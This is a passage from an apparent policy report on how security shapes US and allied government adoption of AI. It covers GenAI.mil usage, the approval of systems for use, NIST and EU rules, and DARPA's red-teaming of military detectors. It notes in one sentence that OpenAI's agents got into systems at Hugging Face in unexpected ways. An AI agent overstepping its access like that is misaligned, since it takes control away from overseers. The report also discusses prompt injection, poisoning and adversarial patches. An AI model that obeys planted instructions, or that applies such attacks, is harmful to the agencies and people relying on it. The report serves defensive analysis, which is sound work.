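The US Department of Defense is a useful test because it has capable enemies and its officials often give usage figures. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. In June 2026 the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that the number of employees using AI each month had risen from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in half a year, Military Times reported, which would be a nineteenfold rise. In September James Mazol, a senior official in Michael's office, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026).

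The starting figure of 80,000 is doubtful because officials give different dates for it. In June Michael dated it to December 2025, but a month earlier he had dated it to "a year ago" (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). Mazol dated it to the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025.

The baseline looks too low given the use of NIPRGPT, an older Air Force chatbot. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, NIPRGPT had 80,000 users within three months of its launch in June 2024 and 700,000 before it closed in December 2025. The 700,000 probably includes everyone who ever tried it, so the monthly number would have been lower. But many of the GenAI.mil figures also count users that way. If total users are compared for both, growth may have been closer to twofold than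 nineteenfold.

The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, counted more than a million "unique users" of GenAI.mil in two months, according to its February 2026 press release *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. A June release from the Department of War (2026) said over 1.6 million personnel "have used" the platform. That total would include someone who opened it once in December and never returned. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* nevertheless describes 1.7 million people as "actively using" it, and Michael, the Pentagon's CTO, said in June that 1.5 million were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026).

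The number of prompts makes Michael's claim hard to believe. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the platform had 1.3 million users and had processed 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per user in a little over five months. At one prompt each per day, 1.5 million people would have reached 57 million in 38 days. Mazol more plausibly estimates that half a million people, or one in six of the staff, use the platform almost every day.

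The latest figures contradict each other. On 22 September, Mazol gave his total of 1.7 million users. The next day Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, gave a weekly figure, which MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports as up to 2 million and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports as more than 2 million. A platform can't have more users in a week than it has ever had in total, so at least one official was wrong. Mazol may have repeated an old total, since *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stanley had already given the 1.7 million figure by early July. The platform added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, which could have attracted new users.

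### What the users do with it

Most of the known uses are office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* mentions memos, slides and the paperwork for awards. Michael described staff who use it to write job descriptions, and others who load documents into it to draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Jacob Glassman, another official in his office, said an understaffed team had used it to produce its best report in five years. Both men were promoting the platform, and Glassman didn't identify the report.

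Managers also pushed staff to use GenAI.mil, so the number of users partly reflects compliance. Glassman said that staff were "pressurized to use it" after the department had lost many experienced employees, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). He expected some people, such as mechanics, to have little use for it.

Some uses are closer to military operations. A task force working with the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut a cybersecurity job from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. The Army also built a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. A mistake by the cybersecurity agent could leave an intruder undetected, which is more serious than the delayed enlistment a chatbot error might cause.

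Michael said the earlier numbers were low because staff who already used AI at home didn't know where to find it at work or what the rules allowed. The department "just blew through that", he said, by putting Gemini on its unclassified network. He didn't claim that anyone had first made the model harder to fool. His account counts against the idea that weaknesses in the models kept ordinary staff from using AI.

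Conventional cybersecurity may still have widened adoption by protecting data better, even though prompt injection remained unsolved. The department's versions of the models keep staff data out of the systems that serve the public, and BGR reports that Gemini is allowed to handle sensitive but unclassified information there. Without that separation, lawyers and security officers might have objected to many of the same uses.

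### How deep the adoption goes

The platform's rapid growth was mostly on an unclassified network. In September Mazol said the department would also put advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks and into its most closely guarded programmes. Michael explained in June that secret work needs a specialised cloud, isolated from other systems, which commercial providers' ordinary data centres can't supply. Security requirements therefore make classified use slower and more expensive, even where it is allowed.

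Officials complain more about capacity than about attackers. Stanley said that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". The department requested close to $30 billion in 2027 funding for supercomputers and the infrastructure to power them. Some of that need comes from the separate cloud for secret work, but if millions of people wanted to use large models, the department would run short of computers even if it had no adversaries.

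Data are another constraint. The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys the armed forces' supplies, is still standardising its records so that AI can predict shortages, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Inconsistent practices had made information hard to share across the agency.

The number of agents is a poor measure of how deeply the department has adopted AI. Staff had built 100,000 by April 2026, and the department claimed hundreds of thousands in a June release, although Stanley was still quoting "more than 100,000" at about the same time. In these totals, an agent that formats memos counts the same as one that can change a database.

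Army Cyber Command began building AI agents in April 2026 and now uses them in roles that include network analysis. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that his staff decide task by task what an agent may do alone, and give it more autonomy as it proves reliable. All of the agents' work still had a human in the loop, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

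This is what one would expect if security limited the depth of adoption, but also if the agents made too many mistakes. Eubank talked about watching the agents learn and retraining them, but didn't mention anyone trying to deceive them. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing whether he would give more freedom to an agent that was harder to hijack but no more accurate. At the same event, Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, warned against holding back "because of potential fears".

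Michael also said that people draw up target lists "independent of AI", while AI can help choose when to strike a target they have selected. This limit is fairly narrow because it covers only one decision. AI's bad advice about the weather or the position of allied forces could still get people killed.

### Obstacles that federal agencies report

The best official evidence on obstacles to adoption is *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO asked officials at 12 agencies, including the Department of Defense, what challenges they faced with generative AI, and sorted the ones they mentioned most often. The table shows how many agencies mentioned each.

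| Obstacle | Agencies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Existing federal policy | 10 |
| Access to computing and other technical resources | 8 |
| Funding | 7 |
| Hiring and training staff | 6 |
| Keeping rules on appropriate use up to date | 6 |
| Biased or false output | 5 |
| Data-security rules that may prevent research | 5 |
| Delays in authorising commercial services | 3 |
| Cybersecurity threats to the AI systems | 2 |

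Only Defense and Energy said that generative AI systems faced cybersecurity threats and needed work to reduce their vulnerabilities. Taken alone, that puts attacks on AI well below money and skills as a concern.

But other rows in the table also involve security. Ten agencies mentioned policy, which includes law on cybersecurity and privacy as well as purchasing. The delays came from FedRAMP, a programme that checks the security of cloud services before agencies may use them. Six agencies, half the sample, mentioned at least one of the three other security obstacles: the data rules, the FedRAMP delays or the threats to AI systems. Most of this concern is about the confidentiality of data, which the government would protect in any software.

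The counts show how many agencies mentioned an obstacle, not how many projects it stopped, so a problem that ended a large project would count the same as a minor annoyance. GAO chose agencies that had publicly reported using generative AI, so the counts would also leave out any agency so worried about attacks that it used none.

At the 11 agencies that had to publish lists of their AI uses, generative AI projects rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. These totals overstate how many projects were in use. Of the 282, 56% had not got that far, with 84 still at the stage of a written need and 75 being bought or developed. The rest included projects that agencies had already retired. About 61% of the projects supported agencies' internal work, such as searching for information and summarising reports, so the civilian pattern is similar to the military one.

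GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) looks at how agencies buy AI. An anonymous summary of the report, k4i's *Federal Agencies Are Buying AI Fast*, lists six groups of challenges from 13 purchases, which range from facial recognition at airports to software that detects seizures. The challenges are expertise, rights over data and intellectual property, slow purchasing, unclear requirements, testing and opaque prices. Security isn't one of the six groups, though testing could cover resistance to attack. A study of purchases would also probably miss projects that security officers rejected before anyone asked for bids.

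### Why sellers' evidence needs a discount

People who sell security often say it plays a much larger role in AI adoption. In Nextgov's *Unleashing AI across the US government*, Terry Halvorsen, a former chief information officer of the Department of Defense, argues that the government's most valuable data stay out of AI because software must decrypt them to analyse them, and an intruder might then read them from the computer's memory. He says this risk is often a "complete showstopper" for classified data because legal teams won't approve it.

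Halvorsen knows the department well. He accepts that agencies are deploying AI quickly, and his claim is about how deeply they use it. But he now develops IBM's business with federal customers, recommends technology that processes data without decrypting it, and names no cancelled project. His estimate that the department uses about 5% of its data on its best days doesn't show how much of the rest goes unused because of security. The plans to put models on secret networks also suggest that the department sees isolating the computers as another solution.

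A security vendor's survey can exaggerate how much security concerns limit adoption. Suppose a vendor asks 200 customers to tick every obstacle they face, and 120 tick security. Of those 120, 90 go ahead as planned, 24 restrict what the system can do and six cancel. The vendor can report that security is an obstacle for 60% of firms, although it restricted adoption in only 12% and prevented it in 3%. A security vendor's customers may also worry more about security than other firms do, and someone who has just read a page of questions about attacks is more likely to tick the box.

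Few surveys include a follow-up a year later to find out what firms decided. Some firms that reported a serious concern will have bought the AI system anyway, while others will have quietly dropped it and will be missing from the next survey of users. To count refusals, a researcher would have to start with a list of proposed projects and follow each one, including those that never got a budget.

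Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, warned in November 2026 that AI could piece together military secrets from separately protected records. Broadcom has a commercial interest in such warnings, but this one may still be right, since Department of Defense officials with no product to sell had raised much the same problem with GAO.

### Decisions that security did and didn't change

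GenAI.mil went ahead despite security objections. Some early users liked its protections, but others worried about leaks and attacks through prompts. The platform can draw on web pages and documents that users upload, and an outsider could plant instructions in either. Michael answered such concerns by saying that there was "risk in everything" and that the rules were like those for a web browser. The comparison is weak because an agent may act on a misleading sentence that a browser would only display. By June, 50,000 people had signed up for training, about one for every 30 users. Five of the six military services had already made GenAI.mil their preferred platform within two months of its launch, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

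ChatGPT reached the Pentagon's generative AI portal much later than its announcement suggested. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department announced its partnership with OpenAI in February 2026 and that OpenAI planned in June to start in July, but staff got access only on 31 August. Security concerns could explain the delay, but so could contracts, engineering or a shortage of computers. Anthropic's exclusion from the department's deals isn't a good example of security slowing adoption either, since that dispute concerned the company's limits on military use.

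The evidence of restrictions is firmer. All 12 agencies in GAO's first study limited generative AI in some way. The Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, allowed commercial tools to handle only public information, so that sensitive data wouldn't leak through them. The Department of Veterans Affairs banned the use of its sensitive data with public AI services. These rules let staff use AI widely but keep it away from the files where it might be most useful and most dangerous.

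The clearest refusal came in April 2025, when the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks. Chiulli, the official who ordered the block, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Army needed a governance framework and "guardrails" before using AI for real work. On this view, NIPRGPT was acceptable for experiments but not for missions. "Guardrails" can mean protection against attackers or against mistakes and careless users, so it's hard to say how much of the decision was about security in the strict sense.

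Within weeks of the block, the Army had deployed a rival platform whose language models it described as secure. The block therefore changed which product soldiers used and probably slowed them down somewhat, but it did not reduce adoption for long. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) maintained that its chatbot had an authority to operate, which is an official's formal decision to accept a system's risks and allow its use. That approval did not satisfy the Army, although both services belong to the Department of Defense.

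## How governments approve AI systems for use

The US government uses the same basic procedure to approve nearly all its computer systems, including those built with machine learning. The approval, called an authority to operate, records only that one official accepts a system's risks. Another official with different networks to protect can look at the same evidence and refuse, which is why the Army could block a chatbot that the Air Force had approved.

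### Getting an authority to operate

The procedure follows NIST's Risk Management Framework. Suppose an American agency buys the mail assistant. After deciding who is responsible for what, the agency rates how much harm a loss of confidentiality ($C$), integrity ($I$) or availability ($A$) would cause. "Low" means limited harm, "moderate" means serious harm, and "high" means severe or catastrophic harm. For ordinary federal systems, the highest of the three ratings becomes the overall rating:

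$$\text{impact}=\max(C,\,I,\,A)$$

If a leak or a false summary would do serious harm but an outage would only be a nuisance, the assistant is a moderate-impact system. National security systems keep the three ratings separate, so a system can have strict rules on secrecy and looser ones on availability.

The overall rating determines the agency's starting set of controls, which are safeguards such as locking an account after several failed logins. The starting set in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, has roughly 150 controls for low-impact systems, 290 for moderate and 370 for high. The agency adjusts its set to suit the assistant, records its choices in a security plan and puts the controls in place.

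Assessors then read documents and settings, interview staff and run tests to find out whether the controls work. For moderate and high-impact systems, the assessors must be independent of the people who run the system. The agency fixes what it can and lists the remaining weaknesses in a plan of action, with a date for repairing each one.

The authorising official, a senior manager, reads all this and decides whether the agency's work justifies the remaining risk. The official can approve the system, approve it with conditions or refuse. Being personally accountable for the decision may make the official too cautious, as in the electricity example.

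After approval, the agency monitors the system and reports important changes. An authority to operate has often lasted three years, after which the agency repeats the assessment. An agency with good monitoring can instead get an ongoing authorisation, in which the official reviews the decision whenever new evidence justifies it.

### What FedRAMP adds

Most agencies would rent the assistant from a cloud provider, and they would duplicate work if each assessed the same data centre. Under FedRAMP, an independent assessor examines the provider's service once and agencies can reuse the results, but each agency must still authorise its own use of the service.

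Suppose the assistant needs 290 controls and the provider already has evidence for 200 of them, such as guards at the data centre and encryption of stored files. The agency's assessors then have 90 left to check, including who may use the assistant and which folders it can search. This saves the assessors a lot of work if the provider has already been through FedRAMP. If it hasn't, the agency may have to wait, and three of the 12 agencies in GAO's study complained about this. FedRAMP began giving priority to conversational AI services in 2025.

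A FedRAMP authorisation provides much more information about the computers around a model than about the model itself. For example, an assessor can confirm that one customer's letters never reach another customer, but this doesn't show how an AI assistant will respond to a letter that contains a planted instruction.

### Where learned systems fit badly

An official authorises an AI system in a particular state, but suppliers keep changing their models. With ordinary software, an engineer can often read a description of an update and work out which controls it affects. A new version of a language model may change every weight, and nobody can tell from the weights how the model's behaviour will change. If the supplier hosts the model, the agency may not have the weights file, in which case it cannot check the file's fingerprint to detect a change. The agency can ask the supplier to keep an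 approved version available, but suppliers eventually retire old versions.

Suppose a supplier releases a new version every 60 days and a thorough assessment takes 42. An agency can use the latest version for only 18 days before the next one appears. It can stay on an older version, but newer models are often harder to hijack, so this may be the riskier choice.

Assessors also have less to examine in an AI model than in ordinary software. They can read the setting that stops an account from opening a folder, but no comparable setting makes a model ignore orders from strangers. NIST's catalogue of controls includes input validation, which means checking that incoming data has the right form. This works well for a date or a postcode but not for a letter, where almost any sequence of words is valid, including a hostile one. Assessors can read the reasoning that some models write out before they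 answer, though it may leave out things that influenced the answer.

Tests don't fill this gap, because attackers can adapt to a system's defenses. An account lock that engages after five wrong passwords in a test will normally engage again tomorrow, but if an AI system resists 500 planted messages, that is much weaker evidence that it will resist the next one.

The plan of action also suits prompt injection poorly, because it assumes that somebody will eventually fix each weakness, and nobody can say when prompt injection will be fixed. The official therefore has to accept the weakness indefinitely, reject the assistant or limit what it can do. A ban on sending mail outside the agency, for example, is easy to check because ordinary software can enforce it. Such limits are one way that security restricts how deeply agencies adopt AI systems, even when they approve them.

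### Ordinary certification and continuous monitoring

Navy and Marine Corps officials discussed these difficulties at a conference in San Diego in February 2026. MeriTalk (2026) reported that the services were struggling to balance speed and safety under orders to make the Department of Defense "AI-first". The officials said they certified AI in much the same way as ordinary IT, and argued that continuous monitoring could speed up the adoption of AI.

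Treating AI as ordinary IT makes sense for much of the approval work, since an AI assistant runs on servers and uses accounts like any other program. Continuous monitoring could also save time, because an official who can see how a system behaves every day, and can switch it off, may be willing to approve it sooner and for more limited tasks. Army Cyber Command already gives its AI agents more freedom in roughly this way.

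Monitoring a model is harder than monitoring a server, however. Suppose the agency tries 500 attacks on each new version, and five succeed against the old version and ten against the new one. This doubling could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally secure and 15 attacks succeeded in total, at least ten of them would be against the new version about 15% of the time. If the agency had tried 5,000 attacks on each version, and 50 had succeeded against the old one and 100 against the new one, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The agency therefore needs many tests to detect even a large change, and the results are still little evidence of how the model would handle attacks that nobody has invented yet.

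Logs from real use help only if someone can recognise an attack in them. An alarm that goes off after an AI assistant has sent out a secret file can prevent another leak, but it cannot undo the first. Monitoring is therefore a stronger reason to approve systems whose mistakes an agency can reverse than systems whose first failure could be a disaster.

The Department of War's leaders want faster approval. According to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary of the department's AI strategy memo by the law firm Holland & Knight, a primary criterion in future purchases will be whether the latest models can be deployed within 30 days of their public release. The memo lists authorities to operate as possible "blockers" and sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Air University reported that Pete Hegseth, the defence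 secretary, said barriers in authorisation and testing now counted as "operational risks".

Much of the authorisation procedure comes from policy rather than statute, so the board could in principle waive much of it. The department's leaders think that security procedures delay AI, which supports one part of the adoption argument. But they responded by making the procedures easier to waive rather than waiting for models that are harder to attack, and this counts against another part. A 30-day target is also too short for the 42-day assessment in the example. Officials could meet the target by testing only what has changed around the model or, if the supplier gives them early access, by doing most of the work before release.

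### NIST's unfinished overlays

Assessors would have an easier job if they had guidance on what each control means for a machine-learning system. NIST is trying to provide this through overlays, which adapt its catalogue of controls to a particular kind of system. An overlay for AI assistants could, for example, explain what input validation should involve when the input is free text, such as a letter.

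NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* (2025) proposes overlays for five cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

They would cover parts of a system such as training data, test data, weights and configuration settings, and would draw on NIST's taxonomy of attacks.

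Progress has been slow. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. It asked for comments on the outline by 13 February, to use in a first public draft. When NIST updated its overview of the project on 20 October, it still listed no draft of any overlay. The main change was the project's new name, a result of the September order on "Super Intelligence".

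The outline was at an early stage, and NIST (2026) asked readers to comment on its structure, level of technical detail and choice of controls. The outline would help with a system like the drone's detector. The mail assistant, however, is a generative system and, if it can use tools, an agent, and NIST had listed no outline for either kind of system. NIST (2025) also sees value in linking its controls to its advice for AI developers, including draft guidance on preventing misuse, but says this depends on resources.

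NIST's Cyber AI Profile is broader and less detailed. It applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. An organisation can use it to set priorities before choosing specific controls. NIST published a preliminary draft in December 2025. In early 2026, Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, described the profile as a draft that the overlays would complement with more detail on implementation.

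Federal agencies have to use NIST's existing control catalogue for their ordinary systems. The overlays and the profile are guidelines, so an agency will have to follow them only if the government or the agency itself makes them compulsory.

### Guidance from security agencies, Britain and ETSI

In April 2024 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in America, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a guide for organisations that run AI systems built by others. Much of its advice, such as restricting access and keeping logs, would suit any important software. It also recommends steps specific to AI, including keeping model weights in a strongly protected part of the network, checking a model's digital fingerprint or signature before using it, and having outside experts test the system by attacking it.

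Most of the same agencies followed this in May 2025 with *AI Data Security*. It covers corrupted data from suppliers, data poisoned by attackers, and drift, in which the data a system encounters in use gradually becomes less like its training data. It recommends recording where data came from, signing it and checking it throughout the system's life. Signing data, like signing weights, only guards against later tampering, so it would not stop the contractor with the yellow crosses.

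The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. The code sets out 13 principles, covering everything from design to the disposal of data and models, and divides the work among developers, the organisations that operate AI systems and those who control the data. ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025 and turned the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. A standard is easier to use in a contract than government advice, because a buyer can require the supplier to meet it clause by clause.

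The documents largely agree about what to do when a supplier changes a model.

| Guidance | Mainly for | After a change to the model | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | Organisations that run AI built by others | Repeat the full evaluation before using the new version | No |
| *AI Data Security* | Organisations that train or run AI | Check new data and keep reassessing the risks | No |
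| UK code and ETSI standard | Developers, operators and those who control data | Treat a major update as a new version and test its security again | Only if a contract or law requires it |
| NIST overlays | US agencies and AI developers | No published draft | No |

A full evaluation after each update is sensible advice, but it is hard to follow with a 60-day release cycle. None of these documents gives a rate of successful attacks above which an organisation should refuse a system. The documents can help an official check that the supplier worked carefully, but the official still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

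### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must make these systems resilient to outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model, and to limit the damage they cause.

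Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use. The electricity company's system would probably qualify if it were a safety component of the power supply. An assistant that summarises a ministry's mail probably wouldn't, but one that helped assess asylum applications could.

The provider only has to achieve an "appropriate" level of security, which the law doesn't define in numbers. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail, and a provider that follows an officially recognised standard will be presumed to have met the duties that standard covers. ETSI's standard isn't automatically recognised in this way.

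In Europe, providers of most high-risk AI systems, including those used in electricity supply, assess their own systems, and no official formally accepts the remaining risk. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. An American authorising official tries to decide in advance whether the risk is acceptable, whereas the European system relies more on the threat of penalties afterwards.

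The AI Act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so providers have a reason to describe likely changes early. But a provider can't describe precisely how a future model will behave, so replacing the model behind an assistant may be hard to fit under this exception.

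None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply to most of these systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Supporters of the delay argued that companies couldn't comply properly while the standards were missing.

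The law excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. Article 15 therefore doesn't apply to the drone's detector, although the detector faces some of the most capable attackers. If its maker also sold it to a civilian border force, the exclusion wouldn't cover that use.

### The American order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It provides for the government to examine powerful models before release, which is a very different process from granting an authority to operate.

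The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark that measures how good models are at hacking. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building will qualify. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and help the government choose those partners. The partners would use their early access to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

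This examination measures what a model could do to other people's systems, not how well it resists manipulation. A model could score low on the benchmark and still be easy to hijack through a letter it reads. An agency that wanted to use the model would still need an authority to operate.

The order expressly states that its provisions on frontier models must not be read as authorising a compulsory licence. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Developers were already letting the government test models before the order. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to submit models to the centre that became CAISI.

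### Whether the examination has operated

The government met its own deadline of 1 August for the AI framework, but wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether any model has gone through the finished framework.

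Something similar happened before the framework was ready. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public use. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the action on Fable 5 as a ban on foreigners using it. The two accounts may be compatible, since a company that can't check its users' nationality may have to block everyone.

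On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said it did so at the government's request. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) likewise describes a limited release, made under government pressure, to entities the government had vetted.

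The Center for American Progress, which is strongly critical of the administration, concludes that the framework is voluntary "in name only" because a developer that refuses a request knows what happened to Anthropic. The sequence of events makes this plausible but doesn't prove that OpenAI complied out of fear. OpenAI said on the day of the order that it wanted compulsory testing by CAISI, though it can't have wanted the delay, which its chief executive called "bad news". In June and July, the government reviewed a model before its general release, under an informal arrangement whose rules were not public.

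The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outsider with the relevant expertise can catch an error. It proposes that research centres which already do secret work for the government assess the models, with the agencies keeping the final decision, as in FedRAMP. It also recommends that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. An extra assessor would take time and money, though these centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. One reason to keep the benchmark secret is that developers could train a model to do badly on a published one, but this doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing partners.

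CAISI is poorly placed to serve as another outside check. The Associated Press reported that it lost a director within days of his appointment in April 2026 and that his successor resigned after a few months.

Under a separate voluntary accord with the White House, the companies' own auditors are supposed to provide some of the missing scrutiny. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and each company aims to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The controls include monitoring to ensure models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents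 did at Hugging Face. Each company will hire its own auditor, whereas the assessors for an authority to operate report to an official who can refuse to approve the system.

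## Security requirements for military AI

The US Department of Defense authorises AI systems in much the same way as civilian agencies do, but some of its systems have to work against an enemy on a battlefield. The enemy can change part of what the sensors see by painting, covering or moving its own vehicles. A single captured drone may also give the enemy the detector weights used by every drone of the same type, and a disguise that fools the detector will keep working until the army has retrained it and updated the whole fleet.

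The enemy also chooses when to attack. Suppose the drone's detector misses 1% of vehicles on an ordinary day, and the enemy has a disguise that makes it miss 80%. If the enemy uses the disguise only on the first day of an offensive, the average miss rate for the year rises from 1% to about 1.2%, so an official looking at the yearly figure would hardly notice the failure, even if it lost the battle.

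An army can't easily count the successful attacks on its AI, because it may never find out which vehicles its drones missed, whereas an electricity company knows when it has had a blackout.

### Attacking vehicles and aircraft in the field

Nobody has published good figures on how often attacks on AI would succeed in battle. DARPA's *SABER*, a page about its programme for testing such attacks, states that the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Researchers have shown that adversarial patches, poisoned data and model theft can work, but DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) notes that they did so mostly in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could inspect the model's internals.

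DARPA had already run a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019. Its researchers worked on general defences and released tools for testing them. Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) instead aims to build a model red team that attacks military systems under realistic conditions to find out how vulnerable they are. DARPA said in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), written for would-be contractors, that it was not interested in defence, although the red team would share what it learned with the people who run the systems.

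In the red team, some contractors invent attacks, another combines them into a toolkit, and a government team carries them out. The targets are autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the armed forces could field within one to three years. DARPA planned to start the 24-month programme in early November 2025, with field exercises of at least seven days each. It expected little from the contractors at the first exercise, which was mostly meant to measure the systems' baseline performance.

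The attackers may gain access by hacking a system or interfering with its radio signals, but only damage to its AI components counts. Hacking a camera to corrupt its pictures would count, and so would putting a printed patch in the vehicle's path. DARPA also planned to test poisoned training data, but did not promise the attackers that the other side would train on it.

DARPA intended to vary how much the attackers know by giving them white-box, grey-box, black-box or "hidden-box" access, the last of which presumably tells them the least. Comparing the results should show how much an enemy gains from capturing a vehicle. If white-box attacks succeed far more often than the others, the army has a strong reason to protect the weights on board. If they hardly do better, the money would be better spent on something else.

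One bidder asked whether defeating a single sensor was enough. DARPA replied that the red team would need to consider effects on several. The bidders understood that the aircraft would carry ordinary and thermal cameras, and that the ground vehicle would probably also have radar, satellite navigation and lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

An enemy can gain from confusing a military vehicle as well as from deceiving it, so a second sensor helps less than it may seem to. Suppose a camouflage net fools a vehicle's camera in 60% of encounters and, independently, its thermal sensor in 30%. It fools both in only 18% of encounters. But if engineers have programmed the vehicle to stop whenever the two sensors disagree, the net will halt it in the open in another 54%.

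SABER's measure of success partly accounts for this. It covers how much the red team degrades both the system and the decisions of the person supervising it, so an attack that produces a stream of false alarms could score well even if the vehicle never hits anything. DARPA also planned to experiment with measuring how easily the defenders notice an attack, and to count the computing resources that the red team uses. That count would be a useful measure of effort, which Nasr and colleagues did not report for their attacks on language models.

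However, seven days is a short time to gather statistics. If the red team tried one attack 20 times without success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. Testing the same attack at four levels of access, on two vehicles and in different weather would take hundreds of runs.

SABER will also not cover the generative AI assistants that the department has given to most of its staff, because its scope is limited to models that classify sensor data. Outsiders may see little of what the red team finds, since the exercises require a secret clearance and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. DARPA's intended users include the department's operational testing office and US Cyber Command, which can both act on unpublished results.

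### Testing duties for weapons

The Department of Defense's main rules on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, require such weapons to work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents who take countermeasures. A weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request input from its operator. Developers must build in protection against tampering and hacking in proportion to the harm an intruder could do.

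Breaking off an attack is best for people near the target, but an enemy who learns what makes a weapon break off can create those conditions deliberately, as with the vehicle that stops. Testers therefore need to record how often an enemy can make the weapon break off, as well as how often he can make it hit the wrong target.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, sets out procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire tests examine how a weapon damages its target or survives damage itself.

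Britain's equivalent policy has a wider scope. The Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, on dependable AI in defence, in November 2024. It covers the quality, safety and security of AI throughout British defence from development onwards, and applies to both office software and missiles, with more demanding checks for missiles. The US Department of Defense covers weapons in Directive 3000.09 and leaves most other software to its ordinary security procedures. Neither document sets a rate of successful attacks above which a commander must reject a system.

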